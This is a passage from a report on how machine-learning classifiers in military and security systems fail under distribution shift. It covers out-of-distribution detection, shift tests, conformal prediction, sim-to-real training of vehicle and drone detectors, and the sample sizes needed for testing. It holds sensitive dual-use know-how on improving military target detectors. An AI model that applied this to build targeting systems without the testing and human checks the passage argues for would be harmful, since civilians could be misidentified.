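Better logs would help investigators after a strike, but an operator needs a warning beforehand. The Air Force's overconfident missile program gave no warning. Software can produce one without the correct labels by flagging single unusual inputs, comparing a whole batch with the training data, estimating its own accuracy, or giving a set of possible labels instead of one. Each method depends on an assumption about how the new conditions differ from the training conditions.

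### Three scores for a single image

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. The software flags an input if the largest softmax probability falls below a threshold. This assumes that a classifier is less confident about unfamiliar inputs, but the missile program was no less confident about them.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores and ignores their overall size. Scores of 12.2 and 10 produce the same 90 per cent confidence as scores of 2.2 and 0. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores, does reflect their size. It is 12.3 in the first case and 2.3 in the second, though by convention it is written with a minus sign. The assumption is that familiar inputs produce larger class scores than unfamiliar ones.

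A third approach measures how far an input lies from the training data inside the network. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, used a nearest-neighbour version on radar images:

1. Run a reference set of training images through the network and record the numbers in its last hidden layer, 256 per image.
2. Scale each list of numbers to the same length, so that only its direction matters.
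3. Measure the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour in the set.
4. Set the threshold at the distance that 99 per cent of these images stay below.
5. Flag any new image that is further than this from its nearest reference image.

Step 4 sets the false alarm rate at about 1 per cent for familiar images. A related score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image lies from the average of each class, adjusted for how spread out the class is. Both rely on the network placing unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it only rewards the network for separating the classes in the training data.

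### How many unfamiliar images the scores flag

*Open Horizons* (2025) compares four scores on three image networks. The table shows false positive rates at a 95 per cent setting. This seems to mean the share of familiar images that a score rejects when its threshold is set to reject 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A score that ignored the image would reject 95 per cent of familiar images too.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
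|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87% | 85% | 40% |
| Energy | 85% | 85% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 95% | 94% | 52% |
| Nearest neighbour | 92% | 93% | 38% |

The choice of network matters much more than the choice of score. The distance scores are nearly useless on the first two networks. CLIP, which learned from a very large collection of captioned images, does far better, but an operator who wanted to stop 19 of 20 unfamiliar images would still have to reject about two in five familiar ones.

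Unfamiliar things that resemble a known class are harder to detect, and they matter more in security, where the unfamiliar thing is likely to be another kind of vehicle or person. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports three tests on such inputs. At a 95 per cent true positive rate, the energy score's false positive rate was 54 per cent in the easiest test and 95 per cent in the hardest, where it was hardly better than guessing. At its default threshold, the score accepted between 58 and 98 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs that the classifier was highly confident about, and rejected 15 to 22 per cent of familiar inputs.

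Benchmarks can also make a detector look better than it would be in use, by setting its threshold with data that a deployed system would not have. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), which concerns software that identifies radio transmitters from their signals, distinguishes two thresholds. The benchmark threshold is set using known transmitters recorded under the new conditions. A deployed system has no labelled recordings from those conditions, so it has to use a threshold set under the old ones. If a new receiver changes the scores of known transmitters too, the old threshold may produce a very different error rate.

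The radar experiment by Rainey and colleagues is closer to military use. They trained networks on SAMPLE's simulated vehicle images with heavy random noise added, and examined four in detail. The table shows the range across those four.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same kind of noise | 1.3–1.6% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% |
| Real, from matching angles | 16–32% |
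| Real, two vehicle types from a steeper angle | 82–96% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% |
| Pure noise | 100% |

The method flagged every image unrelated to radar pictures of vehicles. It left at least two thirds of the real vehicle images unflagged, although a developer who trained on simulations would most want a warning about the change from simulated to real data.

The flags also didn't match the networks' errors. The method flagged most of the noise-free simulated images, which the networks classified well, and fewer of the real images, which they classified less accurately. For the steeper angle, the network with the most flags was the most accurate of the four. Rainey and colleagues, most of whom work for US Navy and Air Force laboratories, conclude that detecting unfamiliar data can't replace measuring accuracy.

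### Comparing a batch with the training data

A single image may be too little evidence of a shift that is obvious across a thousand. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of testing a whole batch. The best overall used the classifier's own outputs:

1. Run the classifier on held-back images from the training source and on the new batch, and record the probability it gives each class.
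2. For each class, compare the two sets of probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative curves.
3. Raise an alarm if any of these gaps would be very unlikely without a shift. With ten classes and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the limit for each class is 0.5 per cent, because ten tests offer ten chances of a false alarm.

The researchers altered sets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, for instance by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table shows how often the test detected the change.

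| Images in the batch | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium shifts | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large shifts | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

When a change affected only a tenth of the images, the test detected it in 25 per cent of batches of 100 and 54 per cent of batches of 1,000. This is a serious weakness for security systems, because if a detector fails only on aid workers, who make up one person in a hundred, the batch may look almost unchanged.

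The test assumes that the images are independent of each other, but neighbouring video frames are not, and neither are the overlapping slices in the border lie detector's training set. Rabanser and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

An alarm doesn't mean that the classifier has become less accurate. When the training images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other, the test detected the shift, but accuracy did not fall. The test even found a shift between the digit collection's standard training and test sets, partly because the sixes in one set lean slightly more to the right.

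To distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers trained a second classifier to separate old images from new ones, then checked the first classifier's accuracy on the images that the second most confidently identified as new. This required a hundred to a thousand times fewer labels than checking the whole batch. Someone still has to label those images correctly, which is much harder for images of strangers in a street than for images of digits.

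### When unfamiliar clothing looks like more attackers

A change in the number of alerts might mean that threats have become more common. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector that normally flags 0.1 per cent of chest X-rays but flags 5 per cent one January. The paper's method estimates how common the illness has actually become, using only the detector's alerts and its error rates on labelled data from the training source.

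With two classes, the method is one line of algebra. Alerts come from real members of the class and from false positives, so

alert rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

and therefore

base rate = (alert rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a system for detecting attackers has a recall of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If it flags 5.9 per cent of the people in a town, the formula estimates the share of attackers as (5.9 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 1 per cent. With more than two classes, the method solves a set of similar equations.

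Lipton and colleagues make three assumptions. The training data must include every class that occurs in use. The detector must respond differently to each class, so with two classes its recall can't equal its false positive rate. Each class must also look the same as it did in training, so only the base rate can change. The third assumption is the risky one. Suppose people in the town start wearing heavy winter coats, which the training data lacked, and the false positive rate rises to 8 per cent.

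| | Familiar clothing | Winter coats |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 1% | 1% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| True false positive rate | 5% | 8% |
| Alert rate | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Estimated base rate | 1% | 4.3% |

The number of attackers hasn't changed, but the estimate has more than quadrupled. Each extra percentage point in the false positive rate adds about 1.1 points to the estimate. The system can't detect the mistake from the alert rate, because a town where 4.3 per cent of people really were attackers would produce the same 8.9 per cent alert rate with the old error rates.

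The error gets worse if the developer uses the estimate to correct the confidence attached to each alarm. The correction would raise the reported chance that a flagged person is an attacker to 46 per cent, although the true chance has fallen from 16 per cent to 11 per cent since the coats appeared.

A fall in the false positive rate would be easier to notice. If it fell to 4 per cent, the formula would give an impossible base rate of −0.1 per cent.

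Chance errors also matter when the base rate is low. With 1,000 people, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, almost as large as the true rate of 1 per cent. With 10,000 people, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points. A larger sample would not correct the error caused by the coats, because the estimate would only get closer to 4.3 per cent.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

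The same ambiguity affects attempts to estimate accuracy directly. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose a method called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80 per cent of a set of images that came from the same source as its training data but were held back from training. The method finds the confidence level that 80 per cent of the held-back images exceed, say 0.7, and then counts how many new images exceed it. If 60 per cent do, the estimated accuracy is 60 per cent.

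This works only if the confidence level that matched accuracy on the old images also matches it on the new ones. On a collection of satellite images, the estimates were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 12.8 points for averaging the classifier's confidence, even after temperature scaling. The method did worse on kinds of object that were missing from training but belonged to a known class, with an average error between 7 and 18 points depending on the dataset. A detector trained on images of civilians that included no aid workers would be in a similar position.

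Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Even someone who knew the training distribution perfectly and had unlimited unlabelled images from the field could calculate accuracy only with a further assumption that determines how likely each label is for a given image.

A small example shows why. Half of the people in a training set are attackers. A rifle is visible on 90 per cent of the attackers and 30 per cent of the civilians, and the system flags everyone with a rifle. In the field, 36 per cent of people carry one, down from 60 per cent in training. There are at least two explanations:

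| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Fewer people carry rifles, but a rifle means what it did in training | Attackers are rarer, but both groups carry rifles as often as in training |
| Flagged people who are attackers | 75% | 25% |
| People the system misclassifies | 17% | 28% |

The unlabelled footage is identical in both cases, so no method can give the right answer for both from the footage alone. The developer has to choose between the two explanations on other grounds.

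### A set of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right label. For a classifier, one version works as follows:

1. Take labelled images that the classifier did not learn from.
2. Give each image a score for how badly the right label fits, such as 1 minus the classifier's confidence in that label.
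3. Find the score that about 90 per cent of these images stay below.
4. For a new image, include every label whose score is no higher than that.

If the new image comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the right label at least 90 per cent of the time, however poor the classifier is, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. In a security system, a set containing both "attacker" and "civilian" would usefully show that the image isn't enough to tell which label is right.

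The guarantee fails under distribution shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to restore it for one kind of shift by weighting each labelled example by how much more common such inputs are in use than in training. A developer who doesn't know these weights can estimate them by training a second classifier on unlabelled data to distinguish training inputs from inputs seen in use. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from use, the weight is p / (1 − p).

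They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, where the method predicts a range of values instead of a set of labels. They aimed for 90 per cent of the ranges to contain the true value, and 90.2 per cent did when there was no shift. After they shifted the mix of inputs, the share fell to 82.2 per cent. Using the true weights raised it to 90.8 per cent, and using estimated weights raised it to 91.0 per cent.

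Each measurement had only five inputs, whereas an image has many thousands of pixels, so the result may not carry over to cameras. The method also needs the training data to contain every kind of input that occurs in use. If a classifier can separate renderings from camera images perfectly, p is 1 for every camera image and the weight is infinite. The set then has to include every label, so it correctly reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help identify what the image shows.

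Less extreme shifts cause problems too, because a few examples may have most of the total weight. Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard formula for the effective number of examples, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 10 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective number is only 39.

The guarantee is also an average over everyone screened. If 1 per cent of them are aid workers, the system could exclude the right label for all the aid workers and still reach 90 per cent by including it for 91 per cent of the others. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a method that guarantees 90 per cent for every kind of input will, in general, give ranges too wide to be useful.

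And the weights correct only covariate shift, so they don't help when armed men are attackers in the simulation and guards in the town.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm that learns only from familiar classes is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs in every situation, however many examples it gets. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

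*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives two main reasons why a system may be unable to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Familiar and unfamiliar classes can overlap, so the same image could show either. The best decision about such an image also depends on how common the unfamiliar class is, and the training data contains no information about that.

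Detecting unfamiliar classes can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an image in one of those gaps could belong to a familiar class or an unfamiliar one. When there are infinitely many possible images and the detector has limited capacity, adding examples of familiar classes doesn't remove this uncertainty for every unfamiliar class that might appear.

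These theorems are about guarantees that cover all situations, so they don't mean that every detector fails. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, but they also prove that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in both subject and style. That fits the radar experiment, in which the method flagged every photograph of a small object.

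Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier results too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker definition of success, which roughly means that the number of examples needed may differ from one situation to another. Under this definition, several of the negative results become positive. However, a developer who doesn't know which situation a system will face still doesn't know how many examples are enough.

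### A familiar image with the wrong label

All of these methods check for something unusual in the inputs or in the classifier's response to them, so they can miss an error when the mislabeled person closely resembles people in the training data.

In the earlier example of a classifier whose only input is whether a person carries a rifle, half the people carry one in both the simulated and the real village, but the carriers are attackers in the simulation and guards in reality. Confidence, energy and feature distance are the same as in training because the inputs are the same. A two-sample test finds no difference between the villages, apart from its usual rate of false alarms. The label shift formula estimates that half the people are attackers, when none are. Average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy at 100 per cent, when the true figure is 50. Conformal prediction gives every guard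 a set containing only the label "attacker".

Real images contain more detail than that, but the extra detail can make an unfamiliar object look familiar. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes a test on ATRNet-STAR, a radar collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle. After the researchers removed the vehicle from each image, a network still identified its type from the background 63.3 per cent of the time, although guessing would succeed about one time in 40 if all types were equally common. When the scene changed between training and test, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 points. If a new vehicle appeared against a familiar background, a network like this would probably place it close to the training examples in feature space, so a feature-distance score might not flag it.

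A person in unusual clothing or an unusual wheelchair may also be unlike anything in the training data, even though any human observer would recognize them as a civilian. Flagging an input as unfamiliar gives the software a reason to withhold its label, but the flag isn't evidence of a threat. A system that used it as evidence would treat civilians as suspicious because its developers had left people like them out of the training data.

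These methods would also be unlikely to catch the labelling fault that the officers described in Lavender, because the system could flag civil defence workers with high confidence and no sign of a shift. Someone would have to check what the flagged people did for a living. In the village of guards, checking even one of them would expose an error that none of the automatic methods could detect.

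## Which training methods narrow the gap, and by how much?

In experiments on military vehicles, adding a few real examples to the training data narrowed the sim-to-real gap more than any improvement to the simulation did. Checking a few real cases can also expose errors that no automatic method detects.

### Thirty photographs and 12,000 renderings

Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024), in *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, used TNO's collection of web photographs of 15 types of military vehicle and added 12,000 renderings, 800 of each type. They trained two detectors on renderings alone, on 2, 8 or 24 photographs per type, and on mixtures of both. They repeated photographs in the mixtures to match the number of renderings, using each one 400 times when there were only 2 per type.

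The first detector, Mask R-CNN, had already been trained to find everyday objects. The second, Grounding DINO, is a foundation model trained on much larger collections of images and text. The table shows their strict mean average precision on 449 real photographs.

| Photographs per type | Mask R-CNN, photographs only | Mask R-CNN, with renderings | Grounding DINO, photographs only | Grounding DINO, with renderings |
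|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.34 | | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Adding 30 photographs, two per type, to the renderings raised Mask R-CNN's score from 0.34 to 0.56. The model still recognised only 26 per cent of Leopard tanks, compared with 3 per cent when trained on the photographs alone.

The mixture with 30 photographs scored about the same as 120 photographs without renderings, so for Mask R-CNN the 12,000 renderings replaced about 90 photographs. Making that many renderings is not worth the effort for a Leopard, since photographs of it are easy to find online, but it may be for a new vehicle of which few photographs exist.

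These results may overstate the value of a few real images, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection. Some of the improvement may come from learning how web photographers frame vehicles. Thirty drone pictures from another war might help less, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Randomising the simulation

Domain randomisation varies simulated images so widely that real images look like one more variation. For each image, TNO's software picks one of 100 backgrounds with matching light, sets the camera 10 to 100 metres away, turns the vehicle to a random heading, tilts it slightly and chooses one of a few surface textures. This is a mild form of the method, since more aggressive versions include colours and lighting that would never occur in reality.

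In *The effect of simulation variety*, Eker, Heslinga and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on four vehicles that look quite different from one another. A detector trained only on renderings scored 0.76 on real photographs, or 0.95 on the lenient measure. The researchers reduced one kind of variation at a time, for instance by using 4 backgrounds instead of 100, and every reduction lowered the score.

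Variation in the simulation also helped with all 15 types, but it wasn't enough. When trained without photographs, Mask R-CNN scored 0.19 using a simulation with little variation and 0.34 using the full simulation. The 15 types include several similar tanks and howitzers, and the renderings may not show the small differences between them well enough.

Developers can also vary the training images after rendering them. In *Improving Object Detector Training on Synthetic Data*, Ruis, Liezenga and colleagues (2024) improved detection on real images this way, for example by blending two images into one.

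The German Aerospace Center's drone detector offers some evidence that variety in the training data matters more than a close match to the place of use. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* describes how researchers first trained it on 10,446 renderings designed to resemble their real test recordings, all from one site. They then used 131,238 much more varied renderings and 5,200 real photographs from other places. In test recordings with mostly trees in the background, the share of drones the detector missed fell from 34 to 14 per cent. With mostly buildings, it fell from 45 to 21 per cent, but the share of detections that were false rose from 7 to 17 per cent. The number of renderings, their variety and the real photographs all changed at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

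### Where realism matters

More detailed 3D models can help, but uneven detail across models biases the detector. TNO's model of a T-90 tank had 12,261 surface polygons, while its model of an M109 howitzer had 625. In *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues noticed that the detector recognised types with detailed models far more often, and tended to mislabel other vehicles as those types.

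The researchers simplified the detailed 3D models to about 1,000 polygons each. This spread the errors more evenly, but Grounding DINO's score fell from 0.35 to between 0.30 and 0.32, depending on the method. They recommend adding detail to the crude models instead, but they did not test this.

Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, found that less realism can help too. They trained a detector on 9,000 real infrared images that showed eight types of vehicle from the front and rear, then tested it on side views. It scored 0.900 on the lenient measure. Adding 9,000 rendered images, most of them side views, raised the score to 0.946. The researchers then improved the renderings as follows:

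1. Find two types of vehicle that the detector often confuses.
2. Hide random parts of the images to measure which parts contribute most to the right and wrong labels.
3. Make the features that distinguish the two types more prominent in the 3D models, or the features they share less prominent.
4. Render the images again and retrain the detector.

The detector had labelled a civilian SUV as a BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier in 57 cases, apparently because the SUV's hot bonnet looked like the BTR-70's exhaust. The researchers removed unrealistic reflections from the simulated SUV's sides and rear, and the errors fell to 24. An anti-aircraft vehicle's hot engine caused similar confusion, so they made the simulated engine much darker than a real one. The two changes together raised the score to 0.961. The researchers used test images to find the confusing features, so they may have partly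 tailored the changes to the test.

Hofmeijer and colleagues report in their review that adding variation often helps more than adding realism. The vehicle experiments suggest, more narrowly, that accurate simulation matters most for the details that distinguish one class from another. For people, those details might be a guard's badge or the way someone holds a tool, and a designer would have to know about them in advance.

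More accurate physics improved the radar classifiers, but its value can depend on how the data is presented. The TNO overview by Heslinga and colleagues describes a sonar classifier trained on about 1,000 simulated views of two dummy bombs, along with real seabed clutter. With sonar images as input, it performed almost as well on real recordings of the dummies as on simulated ones. It did much worse on the real recordings when it used plots of the dummies' echoes at different frequencies and angles, even though the same simulation had produced both kinds of simulated data.

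### Making renderings look like photographs

Image translation changes the style of a synthetic image to resemble real ones while keeping the layout, so the labels remain valid. Fokkinga and colleagues tested a version of this in 2026 with the diffusion model FLUX:

1. Tune FLUX on 8 or 24 photographs of one type of vehicle.
2. Render the vehicle and reduce the rendering to an outline.
3. Let FLUX fill in the outline, guided by a text description of the surroundings.
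4. Reuse the rendering's box and label for the new image.

The researchers compared the results with the original renderings and with FLUX images made from text alone, using 150 images per type from each source. The table shows the lenient scores of a third detector, RF-DETR, on TNO's 449 test photographs.

| Training images | 8 photographs per type | 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 0.63 | 0.83 |
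| Photographs and FLUX images from text | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Photographs and FLUX images from outlines | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Photographs and renderings | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Photographs, renderings and FLUX images from outlines | 0.83 | 0.89 |

When the detector trained without real photographs, the translated images gave a score of 0.53, against 0.27 for the renderings that supplied their outlines. But FLUX had already learned from eight photographs of each vehicle type, so the translated images passed on some information from real vehicles. When the detector also trained on those photographs, the translated images were no better than the renderings.

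With eight photographs per type, using both sources gave a better result than using either alone, which suggests that the detector learned different things from each. FLUX images generated from text are still useful when no 3D model is available, as they raised the score from 0.63 to 0.71.

Translation can also work in the other direction. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe methods that leave the classifier unchanged and make each incoming real image look more like the training data. That seems risky for security uses, because a generator that wasn't trained on images of a particular farm tool might redraw it as the most similar object it was trained on, possibly a rifle.

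### Why alignment helps detectors less

Adversarial domain adaptation changes the network's internal features instead of the images. The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which needs labelled simulated images and unlabelled real ones. It has three parts:

1. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers.
2. A task classifier uses those numbers to predict the label, and learns from the simulated images.
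3. A domain classifier uses the same numbers to guess whether the image is simulated or real.

The domain classifier learns to distinguish simulated images from real ones, while the feature extractor learns to produce features that prevent this. The feature extractor minimises L_task − αL_domain, where L_task is the error in predicting labels, L_domain is the domain classifier's error, and α sets the weight on L_domain. If training succeeds, the features no longer indicate an image's source, and a rule learned on simulated images may work on real ones.

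Hofmeijer and colleagues report that training a network against a domain classifier, which tries to tell simulated images from real ones, helps object detectors less than image classifiers. They give no score for military images. In image classification, one object often fills the picture, whereas a detector has to find small objects in a large scene. A tank that covers 40 by 20 pixels takes up less than a thousandth of a one-megapixel image, so a domain classifier applied to the whole image mostly compares simulated fields and skies with real ones. Training can then make the network represent simulated and real backgrounds more similarly without doing the same for tanks.

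A detector must also place a box around each object, and the link between features and boxes may differ between simulated and real images even after the features are aligned. Newer methods therefore align the features of individual objects as well as the whole image, and are designed to keep labels and boxes consistent.

Aligning simulated and real features may not be necessary. The TNO overview examined the features of the Mask R-CNN that scored 0.76 after training on renderings and 24 photographs per type. The features of simulated and real images still formed clearly separate groups, yet the detector worked on the real images.

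For people, alignment could even do harm, by giving simulated attackers and real guards the same features and therefore the same label.

### When synthetic images stop helping

The benefit of TNO's renderings shrank quickly as the number of photographs grew. They added 0.29 to Mask R-CNN's score with two photographs per type, 0.14 with eight and 0.04 with 24. The simulation with little variation added nothing with 24 photographs per type.

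These experiments stopped at 24 photographs per type, so they don't show the point at which synthetic images start to do harm, though the theory of Ben-David and colleagues predicts that there is one. In the experiment by Waite and colleagues, most shooter detectors trained on synthetic images and then real ones did no better than the detector trained on the same real images alone.

The order of training also matters. In *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024) trained tank detectors at the US Military Academy on 508 real drone-style images, most of them apparently from the war in Ukraine. They added either 1,254 game-engine images or 810 images from a diffusion model, and tested the detectors on 183 real images.

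Mixing real and synthetic images gave lenient scores of 0.700 and 0.719 for the two kinds of synthetic data. Training on synthetic images first and real ones second gave 0.695 and 0.716, too close to the mixed results to show which method is better. Both methods scored roughly 10 per cent higher than training on real images alone. Training on real images first and synthetic ones second brought no significant improvement, probably because the detector adjusted to the synthetic style in the second stage.

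A higher average score can also hide an increase in some errors. When Mital and colleagues first added renderings, their detector mistook the background for a vehicle much less often, but it confused some vehicles with each other slightly more often, including a civilian SUV and an armoured personnel carrier.

### The strongest case for simulation

Replacing 90 web photographs is a modest achievement, but simulation can also depict scenes that nobody could photograph in time, such as a new vehicle in a snowstorm or a crowd fleeing through smoke. It can change one condition while keeping everything else the same, which almost never happens in real recordings.

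Project Maven's results in snow leave open whether the snow hid the tanks or the model had not been trained for snow. A developer could find out by training one model with rendered snow and another without it, then testing both on the same snowy scenes. If both did badly, the snow was probably hiding the tanks. If only the second did badly, the problem was the lack of snow in its training data.

Simulation could prepare a sonar system for a particular place. Sound travels differently in shallow and deep water and in summer and winter. In another experiment in the TNO overview, classifiers that had never encountered the local conditions always did worst, while those trained on targets simulated in those conditions did much better. A navy can measure the water before a mission, so it could generate suitable training data in advance. But the test data was also simulated, so the experiment doesn't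 show how well this would work at sea.

Simulation can also help find failures before a model is used. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which synthetic test data gave better estimates of a model's performance on minority groups than a small real test set did. They consider simulation much less explored for testing than for training.

A simulated test is informative only if the detector fails in it under the same conditions as in reality. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024), in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, studied this with road traffic. They rebuilt a junction in Eindhoven in a game engine, by day and night and in dry and wet weather, and used an existing virtual copy of street scenes from Karlsruhe. They concluded that simulation can approximate real performance, but it remains hard to show that a simulation represents reality.

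In SHIFT, a large simulated driving dataset, changes such as worse weather lowered detection scores in ways similar to those seen in real recordings. But detectors did best under clear skies in the simulation and under overcast skies in reality. A failure in simulation is therefore a good reason to look for the same failure in real data, but good simulated results are weak evidence that the system is safe.

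### Correcting an AI pilot in flight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, to flight-test AI pilots that had learned air combat in simulators. According to DARPA's April 2024 announcement, the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. By the end, the AI was flying practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over at any time, but DARPA said they didn't need to during the dogfights.

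The tests show that simulation can be a useful starting point when developers can keep comparing it with reality. If the aircraft turned more slowly than the simulator predicted, its instruments recorded the difference at once, and engineers could correct the software before a later flight. The tests don't show how good the AI was at combat, because DARPA did not say who won.

That kind of correction is much harder for a system that labels people as attackers or civilians, because real examples of attackers are rare. TfL's year-long trial, for example, included no real weapons incident.

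The correct label may also be in dispute, as it is for the men killed in the Barisha strike, and no instrument on a drone can resolve that dispute. Sometimes the correct label becomes clear only after people have died, as with the school in Minab, and no safety pilot can take over after the missile has hit.

When developers have only a few real examples, each wrong label also does more damage. In TNO's mixture with two photographs per type, the training images for each type were 800 renderings and 400 copies of each photograph, so one photograph of the wrong vehicle would make a quarter of them wrong. An expert could spot a mislabelled tank, but reviewers who judge people from the same footage as the system may repeat its mistakes. Suppose a system flags 100 people, of whom 10 are attackers, and reviewers confirm those 10 and 40 of the civilians. If the developer then uses the 50 confirmed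 cases as real examples of attackers, four out of five will be civilians.

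## What testing would show that a system works on the people it will meet, and who requires it?

Wrong labels spoil a test as well as a training set, so a test needs real cases with labels known to be correct. It also needs many more cases than most developers have, because ruling out a small error rate takes thousands of trials.

### Three thousand people without a mistake

If a system screens about 3,000 harmless people without a false alarm, and each person is an independent trial, the test shows with 95 per cent confidence that the system's false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000. A system that wrongly flags 1 harmless person in 1,000 would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of achieving that result. For other limits, the number of people needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

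| False positive rate to rule out | People needed, no false alarms | People needed, one false alarm | Possible false alarms per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 10 |

A system that passed the test for a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 could raise up to 1,000 false alarms among a million people. If ten of those people were armed and the system found them all, as few as 1 in about 100 alarms would be correct.

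Even a system with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm among 3,000 people and so failing the test. Testers should therefore decide in advance how many errors to allow and how many people to test. If they keep adding people until the result looks good, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

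Testing recall takes fewer trials, but the subjects are much harder to find. To show that a system detects at least 90 per cent of attackers, testers would have to run it on 29 real attackers without a miss.

### Separate groups and separate towns

The result from the 3,000 people applies only to the mix of people they were drawn from. A system could pass a test on 2,900 local men and 100 women in unfamiliar dress, and still wrongly flag one in 50 such women. To make the same claim about each of six groups, a developer needs to test 3,000 people from each, or 18,000 in total. Being 95 per cent confident about all six groups at once requires about 4,800 from each.

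The National Physical Laboratory's test of police face searches shows that a test with thousands of searches can still include too few people from one group to measure that group's error rate precisely. At the strictest threshold, the software produced no false positives in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. But many of these searches used different pictures of the same person, because the laboratory had only 401 volunteers. Only 60 of them were Black women. If each woman counts as one trial, the absence of errors rules out only false positive rates above about 5 per cent for that group. Repeated searches for the same women add some information, but less than the same number of searches for different women would.

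Counting video frames can make a test seem larger than it is. A day of footage from one town's market may contain a million frames, but it shows perhaps 2,000 people in one kind of weather. If the question is whether the system works in towns in general, the whole town counts as one trial. To be 95 per cent confident that the system works in at least nine towns out of ten, testers would have to choose 29 towns at random and find that it works in every one. An army can't do that in territory the enemy holds, so any claim about such places depends partly on judgement.

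### Operating limits

No test covers every place, so a developer can state the limits of its evidence by listing the places, seasons, sensors, viewing angles and groups of people tested, with the number of independent cases and errors for each. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper on data for military AI from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says that test data should represent the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, and that real-world data should complement standard benchmarks to show how the system performs in its actual context.

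A varied training set doesn't remove the need for such limits. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes, including tropical ones, but validated only in temperate Europe. Its developers would keep adjusting it until it did well there, and it could get worse in the tropics without anybody noticing.

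Any rule that sets a limit should also say when to retest. A new camera, another season, a different town or an updated model can make the old results irrelevant, and a full retest at the 1 in 1,000 limit takes another 3,000 people. As a compromise, operators could repeat a small test often and run the full one only after changes that the small test, or a statistical drift alarm, suggests are harmful. For each alert, they would also have to log the model version, input, label, confidence and reviewer's decision. They would have to record what turned out to be true as well, so that they could count errors and not just alerts.

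### Silent trials and abstention

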